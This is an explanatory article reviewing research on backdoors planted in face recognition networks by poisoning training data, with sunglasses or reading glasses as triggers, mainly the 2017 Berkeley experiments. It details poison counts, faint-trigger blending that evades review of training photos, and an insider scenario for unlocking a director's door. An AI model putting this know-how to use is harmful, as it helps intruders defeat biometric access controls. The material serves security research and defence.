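# Backdoors in face recognition triggered by sunglasses and reading glasses

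## Face recognition, poisoned training data and backdoors

Face recognition identifies people from images of their faces. Employers use it to control entry to buildings, banks to authenticate customers in mobile apps, and airports to check passports and boarding passes. Modern systems use deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets these weights using a large collection of labelled photographs.

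Anyone who can slip wrongly labelled photographs into a face recognition system's training data may be able to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that the network learns in training and that appears only when a certain object or pattern, the *trigger*, is in the image. In the experiments described here, the trigger is usually a pair of sunglasses or reading glasses. The system recognises everybody normally until someone puts the glasses on, then identifies the wearer as a different person, whom the attacker chose in advance. The work on glasses begins with *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, a Berkeley study by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017).

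### Closed-set and open-set systems

A *closed-set system* assigns every face to one of the people it was trained on. Take a firm with 200 employees. The photograph enters the network as a grid of pixel values, and the last layer produces 200 scores, one per employee. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If *s*ₖ is the score for person *k*, the probability for that person is

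*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

so that all 200 probabilities are positive and add up to 1. With only three employees and scores of 6, 2 and 1, the probabilities would come to roughly 98%, 2% and just under 1%. The system names the person with the highest.

A courier who has never worked at the firm also gets 200 probabilities that add up to 1, so the system would match the courier to whichever employee has the highest one. Designers therefore often add an acceptance threshold. Chen and colleagues set theirs at 0.85. If no employee's probability is above that, the system answers "not sure" and the door stays shut. An attacker must then push the chosen person's probability above 0.85, not merely make it the highest. The threshold doesn't guarantee that strangers are rejected, because the formula can still give an unfamiliar face a high probability of being some employee.

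*Open-set systems* can recognize people who were never in the training data. The network turns a face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (512 in the systems that Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues tested in *SoK*, 2025). Images of one person should produce embeddings that lie close together. The system photographs a new employee once and stores the embedding of this *enrolled photograph*. Later, at the door, it computes a new embedding and accepts the match if the distance from the stored one is below a set limit. The network does not need retraining when staff join or leave.

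*SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) describes an ideal in which any two images of one person lie closer together than any two images of different people. In practice, these distances overlap, so the operator has to choose which errors to tolerate. Raising the distance limit for a match increases the *false match rate*, the fraction of different-person pairs that the system accepts, while lowering it increases the *false non-match rate*, the fraction of same-person pairs that it rejects.

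A deployed system also runs several steps before it compares faces. In the pipeline that Le Roux and colleagues describe, one network finds the face in the picture, an alignment step moves the eyes to standard positions, and another network checks that a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photo or a replayed video. The embedding network runs only after these steps.

Most of the backdoor experiments used closed-set systems, which Le Roux and colleagues object does not reflect current biometrics. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) also notes that practical applications commonly use open-set systems, which work in a fundamentally different way. A high success rate against a classifier of known faces therefore does not establish that an attack would work at a passport gate, and attacks on systems that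 compare faces with enrolled photographs need to be tested separately. However, some open-set networks also learn their embeddings by classifying the people in the training set. *SphereFace Revived* (2021) describes this approach as essentially treating open-set recognition as a many-class classification problem. Such training uses name labels, so wrong labels can enter the training data.

### How poisoned images change what the network learns

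Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The usual measure for classifiers is cross-entropy loss, which for a single photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled person. The loss is about 0.01 if that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The training program adds up the losses over all the photographs and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

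Now suppose an attacker adds *m* *poisoned images* to *n* *clean images*. A clean image carries the right name and does not contain the trigger. A poisoned image contains the trigger and shows one person but carries another person's name. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the resulting training problem as the minimisation of two sums:

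minimise over θ:  Σᵢ ℓ(θ, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(θ, *x*′ⱼ, *t*)

Here θ stands for the weights and ℓ for the loss on one image. The left-hand sum runs over the clean images *x*ᵢ with their correct names *y*ᵢ. The right-hand sum runs over the poisoned images *x*′ⱼ, all labeled with the same name *t*, the person the attacker wants the system to report. The network acquires a backdoor when training makes the right-hand sum small. The developer never writes the formula this way, because only the attacker knows which images are poisoned. The training program processes them all together.

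A few dozen false labels mostly don't do visible damage to the system's everyday accuracy, because the poisoned images all share a visible feature, the glasses, that the clean ones lack. The network can output the director's name when that feature is present and the right name when it is absent, which makes both sums small, the one over the clean images and the one over the poisoned images. If the attacker forgot the glasses and simply labelled five ordinary photographs of a clerk as the director, the two sums would pull in opposite directions on nearly identical images, and no setting of the weights could make both small. Because the clean images are still in the total, any change to the weights that spoiled ordinary recognition would also raise the loss, and training would counteract it.

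The method comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's *BadNets* (2017). They added copies of training images to the training data, each with a trigger on it and a label they chose. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, their street-sign recogniser identified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues explain a backdoor by imagining an attacker who could add a second network that only detects the trigger and overrules the main one. The attacker cannot change somebody else's design, but training can produce weights that do both jobs within the original network. In one of their sign recognisers, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for visual features) that became active only when the trigger was present, while the activity of the others stayed the same with or without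 it. This separation may be less clear for faces with real objects on them. Wenger and colleagues conclude that clean and poisoned images do not produce the clearly different internal behaviour that several defences rely on. Both studies suggest that a backdoor has little effect on accuracy on clean images. When Wenger and colleagues trained a face recognition model with a glasses backdoor, its loss on clean images fell in much the same way as an unpoisoned model's.

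A backdoor can still reduce accuracy on clean images. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that errors on clean images increased with the proportion of poisoned images in the training data. An average can also hide a larger drop in one class. In their street-sign test with a yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%, but accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the attack's target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. That recogniser had only three classes, so the result is weak evidence about a system with hundreds of people in it, but it suggests checking how well a backdoored system still recognises the person the attacker impersonates.

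### An example: the director's door

Suppose the firm with 200 employees replaces its badges with a closed-set system at the door. It trains the system on 90 photographs of each employee, 18,000 in all, and one of the people who collect the photographs wants to get into the director's office. (The firm and its numbers are invented. The setting follows a scenario in Chen and colleagues, who reckon that an insider could easily add a few to a few tens of images to the training set of such a system.)

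An attacker buys a pair of red-framed reading glasses, photographs eight friends wearing them, five times each, and files the 40 pictures under the name of a firm's director. He does not need to know what kind of network the firm uses or see any of the other training photographs.

When the firm trains its system, linking the red frames to the director's name is an efficient way to reduce the loss on all 40 added pictures, because they show eight different faces at various angles and the frames are the main thing they have in common. Before the launch, the firm tests the system on photographs it had held back from training. Nobody in those photographs wears the red glasses, and the accuracy is as good as the firm expected, so the system goes live.

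When the employee walks up without glasses, the system identifies him correctly. If he returns wearing the red glasses and the attack works, the system assigns the director a probability of, say, 0.95, which is above the threshold, and the door opens. He could also lend the glasses to an accomplice who has never been in the building. A colleague who wears ordinary black frames should notice no difference. Chen and colleagues test this separately by counting how often the poisoned system still outputs the attacker's chosen name for people wearing the wrong glasses.

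The attack may still fail at the door, because the evening light is different, the camera may catch the glasses from the side, and the attacker's own face was not among the eight photographed. An attacker without enough willing friends could instead use image-editing software to add glasses to existing portraits. Glasses added this way are a *pasted trigger*, while real glasses on a real face in front of a camera are a *worn trigger*. Worn glasses vary more in position and colour from image to image than pasted ones, so success with a pasted trigger is weaker evidence that the attack would work at a real door.

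### Wearer, target and the measures of success

The *wearer* is the person who puts on the trigger and faces the camera, here the employee or his accomplice. The *target* is the person the system is meant to mistake the wearer for, here the director, who may be elsewhere at the time. The eight friends are a third group, whose faces were used in the poisoned images but who don't need to be at the door.

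"The attack worked better for some people than for others" could mean that some wearers set off the backdoor more reliably or that some targets are easier to impersonate. To tell which, an experiment has to vary either the wearer or the target while keeping the other the same. The differences that Chen and colleagues reported in 2017 were between wearers.

The *attack success rate* is the percentage of test images containing the trigger that the system identifies as the target. Because it counts images rather than people, it can hide differences between wearers. If five wearers each sit for five photographs and 15 of the 25 succeed, the rate is 60%, whether all five wearers succeed in three photographs each or three succeed every time and the other two never do. That difference matters to an intruder. The number of people on the system's list matters too, because a classifier that picked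 names at random would choose a given target 10% of the time with ten people on the list and 0.5% of the time with 200. If the system has an acceptance threshold above 0.7, an image on which the target ranks first with a probability of 0.7 counts as a failure.

The *poison count* is the number of poisoned images, *m*, and the *poison share* is their fraction of the whole training set, *m*/(*n* + *m*). The employee's poison count is 40 and his poison share is 40/18,040, or about 0.2%. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same attack, because 50 poisoned images make up 9% of a training set with 500 clean images but 0.01% of a set with 500,000. Chen and colleagues mainly report counts, while Wenger and colleagues report shares, which they call injection rates, so readers need to convert the figures before comparing them.

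### Printed glasses that fool an untampered system

Researchers had used glasses to defeat face recognition before anyone used them as a backdoor trigger. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed eyeglass frames with specially computed colour patterns, and people who wore them could pass as someone else. Unlike an attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, theirs acts after training, cannot change that data, and relies entirely on the pattern on the frames to fool a network that has not been tampered with.

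To find the pattern, Sharif and colleagues built on an earlier technique for computing small changes to an image that mislead a network. It starts from a photograph *x* of the wearer and searches for a change *r* that minimises

|*f*(*x* + *r*) − *h*ₜ| + κ|*r*|

where *f* gives the network's probabilities, *h*ₜ is the answer the attacker wants (probability 1 for the target, 0 for everybody else), and κ sets how heavily to penalise a conspicuous change. The weights stay fixed throughout, and the search alters only the image. In a backdoor attack it is the other way round: the glasses are whatever the shop had in stock, and training alters the weights to fit them.

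The search starts from one person's face and has one target, so each pair of frames is specific to that wearer and target. A white man impersonated the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, a South Asian woman impersonated a Middle Eastern man in 88%, and a Middle Eastern man impersonated the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. Because both the wearer and the target differ between these cases, the differences in success rate cannot be attributed to either alone.

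In the main version of their attack, Sharif and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's design and weights, although they demonstrate a variant against a commercial system whose internals they did not know. The backdoor attacker of Chen and colleagues doesn't need that knowledge, but does need a way to get images into the training data. One pair of ordinary glasses can then work for anyone who knows the secret. In the journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues similarly say that a backdoor compromises the network itself, whereas adversarial patterns like those on the printed glasses work on an honestly trained one. To repair its system, a firm that discovers printed frames can look for a weakness in its network, but a firm with a backdoor also has to find the poisoned photographs, because retraining on the same collection may well plant the backdoor again.

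## The 2017 Berkeley experiment with glasses pasted onto photographs

Chen and colleagues attacked two networks, DeepID and VGG-Face, that counted as state of the art in 2017 but are no longer current. Almost every modern model produces embeddings, according to *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), and the usual open baseline is ArcFace, a training method that pushes different people's embeddings apart by angle. DeepID has nine layers, while the benchmark tables in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) pair ArcFace and a later method, AdaFace, with vision transformers and networks of 100 or 200 layers. The 2017 results are best read as a record of what classifiers of that period learned from doctored photographs. The experiment took place entirely in software, apart from a small test in which five people wore real glasses.

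### The attacker, the photographs and the two networks

The attacker in the paper knows nothing about the network's design or weights and has seen none of the victim's photographs. He can only add a few images of his own. Earlier researchers who studied poisoned training data had mostly assumed that the attacker knew the model or the data, or could corrupt about a fifth of the training set, and they usually aimed to reduce the system's overall performance. Chen and colleagues wanted an attack small enough for one dishonest member of a data collection team to carry out. Accuracy on clean images had to stay above 95% so that nobody would suspect a problem.

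The Berkeley researchers took their photographs from YouTube Faces, a collection of 3,425 videos of 1,595 people, using a version that supplies single frames with the faces already aligned. After dropping everyone with fewer than 100 images, they had 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They split these into three non-overlapping sets for training, making poisoned images and testing, with ten test images per person.

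The division simulates the attacker's ignorance of the training data, but fairly leniently. Although the attacker never touches a training image, his pictures come from the same collection and were aligned the same way. An outsider's pictures would come from a different camera, which could cause a problem that the experiment could not run into. The network might learn some quirk of that camera instead of the trigger, and the backdoor would then fail on pictures taken by the victim's own camera.

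DeepID learned from scratch on images shrunk to 47 × 55 pixels. Without poisoning, it identified 97.83% of the test images correctly. VGG-Face has 38 layers and takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, and its developers had trained it on 2.6 million images of 2,622 celebrities. Chen and colleagues kept its first 37 layers unchanged and trained only a new last layer for their 1,283 people. The resulting model reached 99.56%. Some people had far more frames than others, so each pass through the training data drew 90 images per person, or 115,470 in all. That total probably explains why the paper uses poison counts of 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154, which are about 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of it.

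Chen and colleagues took the acceptance threshold of 0.85 from the earlier work on printed eyeglass frames. They dropped it when they tested wrong triggers, so in those tests the target scoring highest, even by a narrow margin, would have counted against them.

### One photograph as the key

Chen and colleagues call the trigger a key. The simplest key they tried, first on DeepID, is a single face photograph *k*. The attacker wants the system to report the target whenever it receives that picture or something very close to it. They define the close pictures as

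Σ(*k*) = { clip(*k* + δ) : every entry of δ lies between −5 and 5 }

Here δ adds a small random amount to the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and clip keeps the results within the permitted range of 0 to 255. All these versions look the same to a person. The attacker samples five of them, labels them with the target's name and adds them to the training set.

In one example the key was a photograph of a man named Kevin Satterfield and the target was Louisa Baileche. After training, Chen and colleagues gave the network the original photograph and 20 new noisy versions. In all ten runs of the experiment, the network identified every version as the target, with a probability of almost 1. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. When they tried a different photograph as the key, the network never identified it as the target.

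Five poisoned images is very few, but the task is also very easy, because the network has to memorise only one picture and the test versions carry the same kind of noise as the training versions. A shift of 5 on a scale of 255 is much smaller than what a turn of the head or different lighting would cause. The result shows that a network of this size can learn a false name for one image without changing its other predictions. It is weak evidence that Satterfield could stand in front of a camera and pass as Baileche.

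### Patterns blended into the whole picture

The other kind of key is a pattern that the attacker can combine with any face. Now the network has to learn the pattern regardless of who is underneath it, which takes more poisoned images. Chen and colleagues began by blending a pattern *k* into an entire photograph *x*:

*x*′ = α*k* + (1 − α)*x*

The blend ratio α runs from 0 to 1. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the photograph and 50 in the pattern, the blended pixel is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170 at α = 0.2 and 125 at α = 0.5. At α = 1, only the pattern is left.

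They used two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. At a ratio of 0.2, the cartoon looks like a watermark, while the noise is still hard to see. At test time, they blended the pattern into every face in the clean dataset, and the ratio could differ from the one in the poisoned images. With 115 poisoned images and the cartoon at a barely visible 0.02, the attack success rate was 37.26% at a test ratio of 0.1 and 83.00% at 0.2. With 115 poisoned images and the noise at 0.2, the rate was 1.83% at a test ratio of 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5. The models always classified the pattern alone, without a face, as the target.

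Accuracy on clean images stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images. The lowest accuracy was 95.59%, with 1,154 images of the faint cartoon.

### Glasses that are faint in training and solid at the door

Nobody can blend a cartoon into their own face on the way to a door, so Chen and colleagues turned to things people wear. They took a picture of black-framed reading glasses and a picture of purple sunglasses from the internet, scaled each to several sizes, and replaced only the pixels that the glasses cover:

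*x*′ᵢⱼ = *k*ᵢⱼ where the glasses cover pixel (*i*, *j*)

*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ everywhere else

For both pairs at medium size, 57 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of around 90%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%, so it did not reveal the backdoor. Chen and colleagues do not break the 90% down by person, so the success rate may have differed between faces.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) also got the pasted sunglasses to work, in *Fine-Pruning*. They used DeepID and 100 images of each of 1,283 people, the same number of people as in the Berkeley experiment, and kept a tenth of the images for testing. They pasted the sunglasses onto the faces of 180 randomly chosen people and relabelled those images as the target. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 97.8%. Their result confirms that the method works, but it does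 not check the figure of 57 because they report how many people were in the poisoned set, not how many images.

Solid purple sunglasses on dozens of training photographs are easy to spot. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the two formulas, blending the glasses into the face only where they cover it:

*x*′ᵢⱼ = α*k*ᵢⱼ + (1 − α)*x*ᵢⱼ where the glasses cover pixel (*i*, *j*)

*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ everywhere else

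They set α to 0.2 in the poisoned images and to 1 at test time. The attacker's needs differ between the two moments. Someone may look through the training photographs, so the glasses there should be faint. At the door the glasses are simply glasses, and nobody checks them against a list. (A reviewer who knows the target could still notice that the photographs show other people. Faint glasses do nothing about that.)

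It may seem odd that a network trained on ghostly glasses responds to solid ones. Rewriting the blending formula helps:

*x*′ = *x* + α(*k* − *x*)

The trigger moves the image a fraction α of the way from the face towards the glasses. If the target's score were a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights *w*, the trigger would add α *w*·(*k* − *x*) to it. Training on faint glasses, at α = 0.2, would have to find weights that make this term outweigh the evidence for the person's real identity. With the same weights, solid glasses, at α = 1, would add five times as much. Real networks are not weighted sums, so this is only an intuition, but in all of Chen and colleagues' blending tests the success rate rose with the α used at test time.

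Later experiments had similar results. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) credits Chen and colleagues with the idea of training on a faint trigger and using a stronger one at test time. Its training images carried a corner pattern with an amplitude of 16 out of 255. Whenever that faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength pattern succeeded essentially always. In *A4O* (2025), the attacker instead weakens the trigger at test time, and the attack succeeds less often as the trigger gets weaker.

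Training images with a faint pattern are harder to spot than those with a stronger one, and they can even work better. The table gives Chen and colleagues' success rates for the noise pattern at a test ratio of 0.2.

| Poisoned images | Ratio 0.1 in training | Ratio 0.2 in training |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 38.48% | 53.74% |
| 230 | 53.77% | 74.70% |
| 577 | 85.92% | 75.02% |
| 1,154 | 95.63% | 93.15% |

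With few poisoned images the stronger training trigger wins, and with many the fainter one does. Chen and colleagues don't comment on this, but a recent theory predicts something like it. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied linear classifiers with two classes, where the test trigger is fixed and the attacker chooses the strength α of the training trigger. For a squared-error loss, they proved that the learned weights line up with the trigger by an amount close to

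*h*(α) = *A*α / (*B* + *C*α²)

For small α this grows in proportion to α, because a barely visible trigger leaves little for the network to learn. For large α it shrinks like 1/α, because a very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that small weights are enough, and small weights produce a weak response to the test trigger. The best strength is α = √(*B*/*C*). Since *C* grows with the share of poisoned images, adding more of them moves the optimum towards fainter triggers, which matches the order in the table.

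The Hello Kitty results don't follow this pattern closely. At a test ratio of 0.1, the fainter training images do better with 115 poisoned images, worse with 230 and better again with 577. Chen and colleagues give one figure per setting and don't report variation over repeated runs, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. Flynn and colleagues did see success peak at a medium strength in an 18-layer network as well, though again with only two classes.

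### Purple sunglasses and black frames

The faint version worked much better with the purple sunglasses than with the black frames. With medium purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate above 90%. (Chen and colleagues report the same for the large size in one place and the small size in another, so only the medium result is clear.) With the large black frames, 57 images gave 7.25%, and with the medium black frames, 115 images gave 22.13%. Every pair and size exceeded 90% only at 577 images, and Chen and colleagues say the black frames require ten times as many poisoned images.

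They suggest this may be because sunglasses cover more of the area around the eyes, so pasting them on changes more of the image and gives the network an easier association to learn. There is decent evidence that area matters. Abad and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*, trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks, most of them with coloured squares as triggers. In one setting with 1% of the images poisoned, widening the square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack's success rate from 40% to more than 90%. Overall, the size of the square mattered more than the share of images poisoned. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) also reports that networks learn larger or more visible triggers faster.

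But area can't be the whole explanation. The black frames cover the same pixels whether solid or faint, yet they did about as well as the sunglasses when solid and did worse only at a ratio of 0.2. Plausibly, solid frames of either kind are stronger than they need to be for the network to learn them, while black frames at a fifth of the strength are too faint to learn from a few dozen images.

Colour is the obvious rival explanation to area, because the two pairs differ in both. Suppose a skin pixel has red, green and blue values of 200, 150 and 120. Black frames blended in at a ratio of 0.2 turn it into 160, 120 and 96, which is a slightly darker shade of the same colour. A purple lens with values of 90, 40 and 130, blended at the same ratio, turns it into 178, 128 and 122. The purple lens changes the pixel less in total, but it lowers red and green while leaving blue almost unchanged, which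 ordinary shadows don't do. The darkening from black frames could be harder to distinguish from the shadows, eyebrows and other dark frames that are common in photographs of faces.

Flynn and colleagues' model gives this some theoretical support. In it, a trigger of a given strength does the most damage along the directions in which the clean data vary least. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a trigger on the same principle, that a change should be large relative to the natural variation between images, not just large in pixel values. Abad and colleagues saw a crude version of this effect with handwritten digits on a black background, where black squares in the corners mostly failed as triggers and white ones worked. They found no colour that was best in every case.

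Chen and colleagues did not test purple frames and black sunglasses with the same outlines in software, which would have separated the two explanations. In their camera test, the sunglasses were black and the reading glasses had red frames, yet the sunglasses were still the easier trigger, which is some evidence for area. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) concludes that the share of poisoned data, the trigger's direction and size, and the clean data jointly determine success, so it may be a mistake to look for a single cause. Chen and colleagues' explanation is probably part of the answer, but their experiment with pasted glasses does not establish it.

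### VGG-Face with frozen layers

Chen and colleagues used VGG-Face to simulate a defender who already has a large collection of trustworthy photographs. The first 37 layers were trained only on clean images and then frozen, so the poisoned images could affect only the last layer, which turns the features from those layers into names.

| Trigger (ratio in training, ratio at test) | DeepID, all layers trained | VGG-Face, last layer trained |
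|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 100% with 5 images | 100% with 5 images |
| Hello Kitty (0.05, 0.2) | 95.70% with 230 | 92.70% with 1,154 |
| Random noise (0.2, 0.5) | 97.43% with 115 | 99.86% with 11 |
| Medium purple sunglasses (1, 1) | around 90% with 57 | 86.30% with 115, 93.13% with 230 |
| Medium purple sunglasses (0.2, 1) | more than 90% with 57 | 85.44% with 577, 95.12% with 1,154 |

Freezing made the sunglasses harder to plant, especially the faint pair. The solid pair needed between two and four times as many poisoned images to reach 90%, and the faint pair needed between ten and twenty times as many. The cartoon also became harder to plant, but the noise pattern became much easier, with 11 images doing better than 115 had on DeepID.

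The last layer can attach a name to a trigger only if the frozen layers react to that trigger. Their earlier training may explain why they react to some triggers and not to others. A network trained on millions of celebrity photographs has learned to give a person the same name with and without glasses, so glasses should have less effect on its features. Faint coloured noise hardly occurs in photographs, so the training would not have reduced its effect, and it may change the features a lot. Image size may also play a part. If Chen and colleagues added the noise before shrinking the pictures to 47 × 55 pixels for DeepID, the shrinking would have averaged much of it away, whereas VGG-Face's larger images would have kept more.

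Most of this fits other findings about frozen layers. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how strong a trigger must be for a given share π of poisoned images. In their simplified model, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) when the features are frozen and as π^(−1/4) when training can adapt them. An attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned images therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong with frozen features, but about three times as strong with adaptable ones. Small networks trained on standard image collections showed the same gap. The theory does not predict the noise result, but DeepID and VGG-Face also differ in depth, image size and earlier training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of frozen layers.

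The protection from freezing layers also depends on the network. When Abad and colleagues froze all but the last layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the backdoor's success rate was close to 0%, and it rose only when they let more layers learn. Three other networks learned backdoors easily even with almost all of their layers frozen. If the firm with the door starts from a well-trained public network, an attacker may need more photographs, but Chen and colleagues' 11 images of noise show that the attacker can also need fewer.

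### Wrong glasses

When Chen and colleagues pasted other reading glasses and sunglasses onto faces, the poisoned network identified the faces as the target 0% of the time. This held for both DeepID and VGG-Face, whether the glasses in the poisoned training images were solid or faint, and even with no minimum probability required. So the network had not learned to associate glasses in general with the target. If the clean photographs included enough people in ordinary glasses, they would have helped prevent that association, because they were labeled with the wearers' real names.

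Chen and colleagues tested only the wrong pairs they happened to choose, and they show only two of them. A pair that differs from the trigger in a small detail is a harder test. *BELT* (2023) calls altered copies that still activate a backdoor "fuzzy triggers" and measures how far a backdoor tolerates them. Someone who searches for a substitute may also find one that looks quite different. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports working alternatives for each of three poisoned two-class image classifiers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats a backdoor as a region in the network's internal features, which any change to the image can reach if it moves the features far enough in the right direction. The 0% result means that a colleague in ordinary glasses is unlikely to be identified as the director by accident, but it is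 little evidence about what an intruder with a copy of the network and time to experiment could do.

A backdoor can also be so specific that it fails when the trigger changes slightly. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), moving a trigger by two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Chen and colleagues' formula puts the glasses on the same pixels of every aligned photograph, in training and at test, with the same colours and viewing angle, whereas real glasses vary more in all three.

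## The 2017 test with real glasses on five people

Chen and colleagues also ran a much smaller test in which people wore the trigger. They photographed five friends from five angles, in both black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses, for a total of 50 photographs without digital editing. The most extreme angles showed little more than the side of the glasses.

The researchers fed these photographs to the networks as image files. They therefore tested how a backdoor responds to real glasses on real faces, but did not test the rest of a door system, such as the check that a live person is present.

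Chen and colleagues first repeated the attack in which one photograph is the trigger. Any of the 50 photographs worked with only five poisoned images and a randomly chosen target. If the test images were again noisy copies of the same file, this is weak evidence about worn glasses. Other photographs did not set off the backdoor, but the paper doesn't mention whether these included a second photograph of the same person in the same glasses. That test would have shown whether the attack still works with a new picture.

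### Four friends for training, the fifth for testing

Chen and colleagues tested the glasses with a leave-one-out design. To test Person 1 in sunglasses, they put the 20 sunglasses photographs of Persons 2 to 5 into the training data under the target's name. They added between 0 and 180 edited images, made by pasting a picture of the same sunglasses, at medium size, onto faces from YouTube Faces, for a total of 20 to 200 poisoned images. After training, they tested the network on the five photographs of Person 1. They then repeated the process, leaving out each of the other four people in turn.

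The training data left out the person who wore the glasses in the test. If photographs of Person 1 had been in both the training and the test data, the network could have learned that Person 1's face belongs to the target, and the attack would have looked successful even if the glasses did nothing.

It also means that every wearer was a stranger to the system, like the accomplice in the example of the director's door. The network has learned the employee's face under his own name, however, so that name competes with the director's. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, compared the two situations with a square pattern pasted onto photographs. Their backdoored network identified about 89% of the people it had been trained on, and nearly all of the strangers, as the target. They suggest that strangers may be easier because their faces contain no features the network has learned.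 The 2017 rates may therefore be somewhat too high for an insider who wears the glasses himself.

The edited images contained faint glasses in the main runs and solid ones in a second set of runs, reported in an appendix. Chen and colleagues found that the faint version needed real photographs as well as edited images, though they give no results for edited images alone. Using real photographs removes much of the benefit of faint glasses, because twenty of the poisoned images then show four people in plainly visible sunglasses, all under somebody else's name, and anyone reviewing the training data could notice them.

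The friends' photographs also introduce the camera problem that the software experiment avoided. All the other training images came from YouTube videos, so the network could have learned to link the look of these photo sessions, and not just the glasses, with the target. Photographs of the same friends without glasses would have been a good check, but Chen and colleagues don't report any. They report that wrong glasses never worked in this test either, but not whether the friends wore them or software added them. The attack worked better for some of the five friends than for others, which we wouldn't expect if the camera were the whole explanation.

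### Results for each wearer

With the sunglasses, the attack on DeepID succeeded in all five photographs of Person 2 and all five of Person 3 once the training data contained 40 poisoned images, 20 real and 20 edited. For Persons 1, 4 and 5, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were harder to use, as they had been when pasted on faintly. With 80 poisoned images, the attack succeeded in at least one photograph in five for every wearer.

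Accuracy on clean images did not drop in any of these runs. The solid version succeeded more often than the faint one and needed fewer poisoned images. Chen and colleagues say that 20 to 40 were enough to create working backdoors with it.

These differences are between wearers, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether all five had the same target. If they drew a new target for each wearer, an unknown share of the variation could come from the targets.

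Despite the small number of photographs, the test is fairly good evidence that real glasses can set off a backdoor. The network had 1,283 names to choose from, and a success required a probability above 0.85 for one particular name. One stranger might happen to resemble the target, but it is unlikely that two would each do so in five photographs out of five. Even the side views sometimes worked. There were too few photographs, however, to establish how often real glasses set off a backdoor, or for whom.

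Wenger and colleagues, who later ran a larger experiment, describe the 2017 results as mixed and note the small set of images. That seems right, but a mixed result may be enough for an intruder. Someone who can try several angles needs only one to work, so a 20% success rate is worse for the defender than it sounds. The risk depends largely on whether the door locks them out after a few failed attempts.

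### The same wearer on two networks

The results on VGG-Face make it doubtful that Persons 2 and 3 have faces suited to this attack. The table shows the rates that Chen and colleagues give for individual wearers and the minimum for the reading glasses.

| Network | Glasses | Wearer | Poisoned images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepID | Sunglasses | Persons 2 and 3 | 40, edited ones faint | 100% |
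| DeepID | Sunglasses | Persons 1, 4 and 5 | 200, edited ones faint | below 100% |
| DeepID | Reading glasses | All five | 80, edited ones faint | at least 20% |
| DeepID | Reading glasses | Person 5 | 200, edited ones faint | below 100% |
| VGG-Face | Reading glasses | Person 5 | 20, all real | 100% |
| DeepID | Reading glasses | Person 4 | 200, edited ones solid | 40% |
| VGG-Face | Reading glasses | Person 4 | 40, edited ones solid | 80% |

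With Person 5 in reading glasses, the attack never reached 100% success on DeepID with up to 200 poisoned images, but it did on VGG-Face with 20. The VGG-Face run used no edited images, because the first 20 poisoned images in each training set were real photographs. Person 4 had two successful photographs on DeepID and four on VGG-Face, where the attack used a fifth as many poisoned images.

Both networks were tested on the same photographs, so at least one picture of Person 5 and at least two of Person 4 failed on DeepID but succeeded on VGG-Face. The failures on DeepID therefore depended on the combination of wearer and trained network.

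Image size is one of several differences between the networks that could matter here. If the glasses are 14 cm wide and take up two-thirds of the picture's width, a rim 4 mm thick is about one pixel wide on DeepID's small images and about four pixels wide on VGG-Face's. Thin red frames could easily disappear on DeepID's images, while large dark lenses would remain visible. This is a guess, but it would explain why the striking improvements that Chen and colleagues mention are all with the reading glasses.

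It is less clear that the network's design is responsible. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two DeepID networks trained on the same data can also differ. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs of this test, and a second DeepID network might have accepted Person 5 in every photograph.

The 2017 paper concludes that VGG-Face's frozen layers offered no extra protection against backdoors triggered by real glasses, although they had made backdoors triggered by pasted sunglasses harder to plant. The physical test shows that frozen layers don't guarantee protection, but it had too few wearers and photographs to show that they don't help on average.

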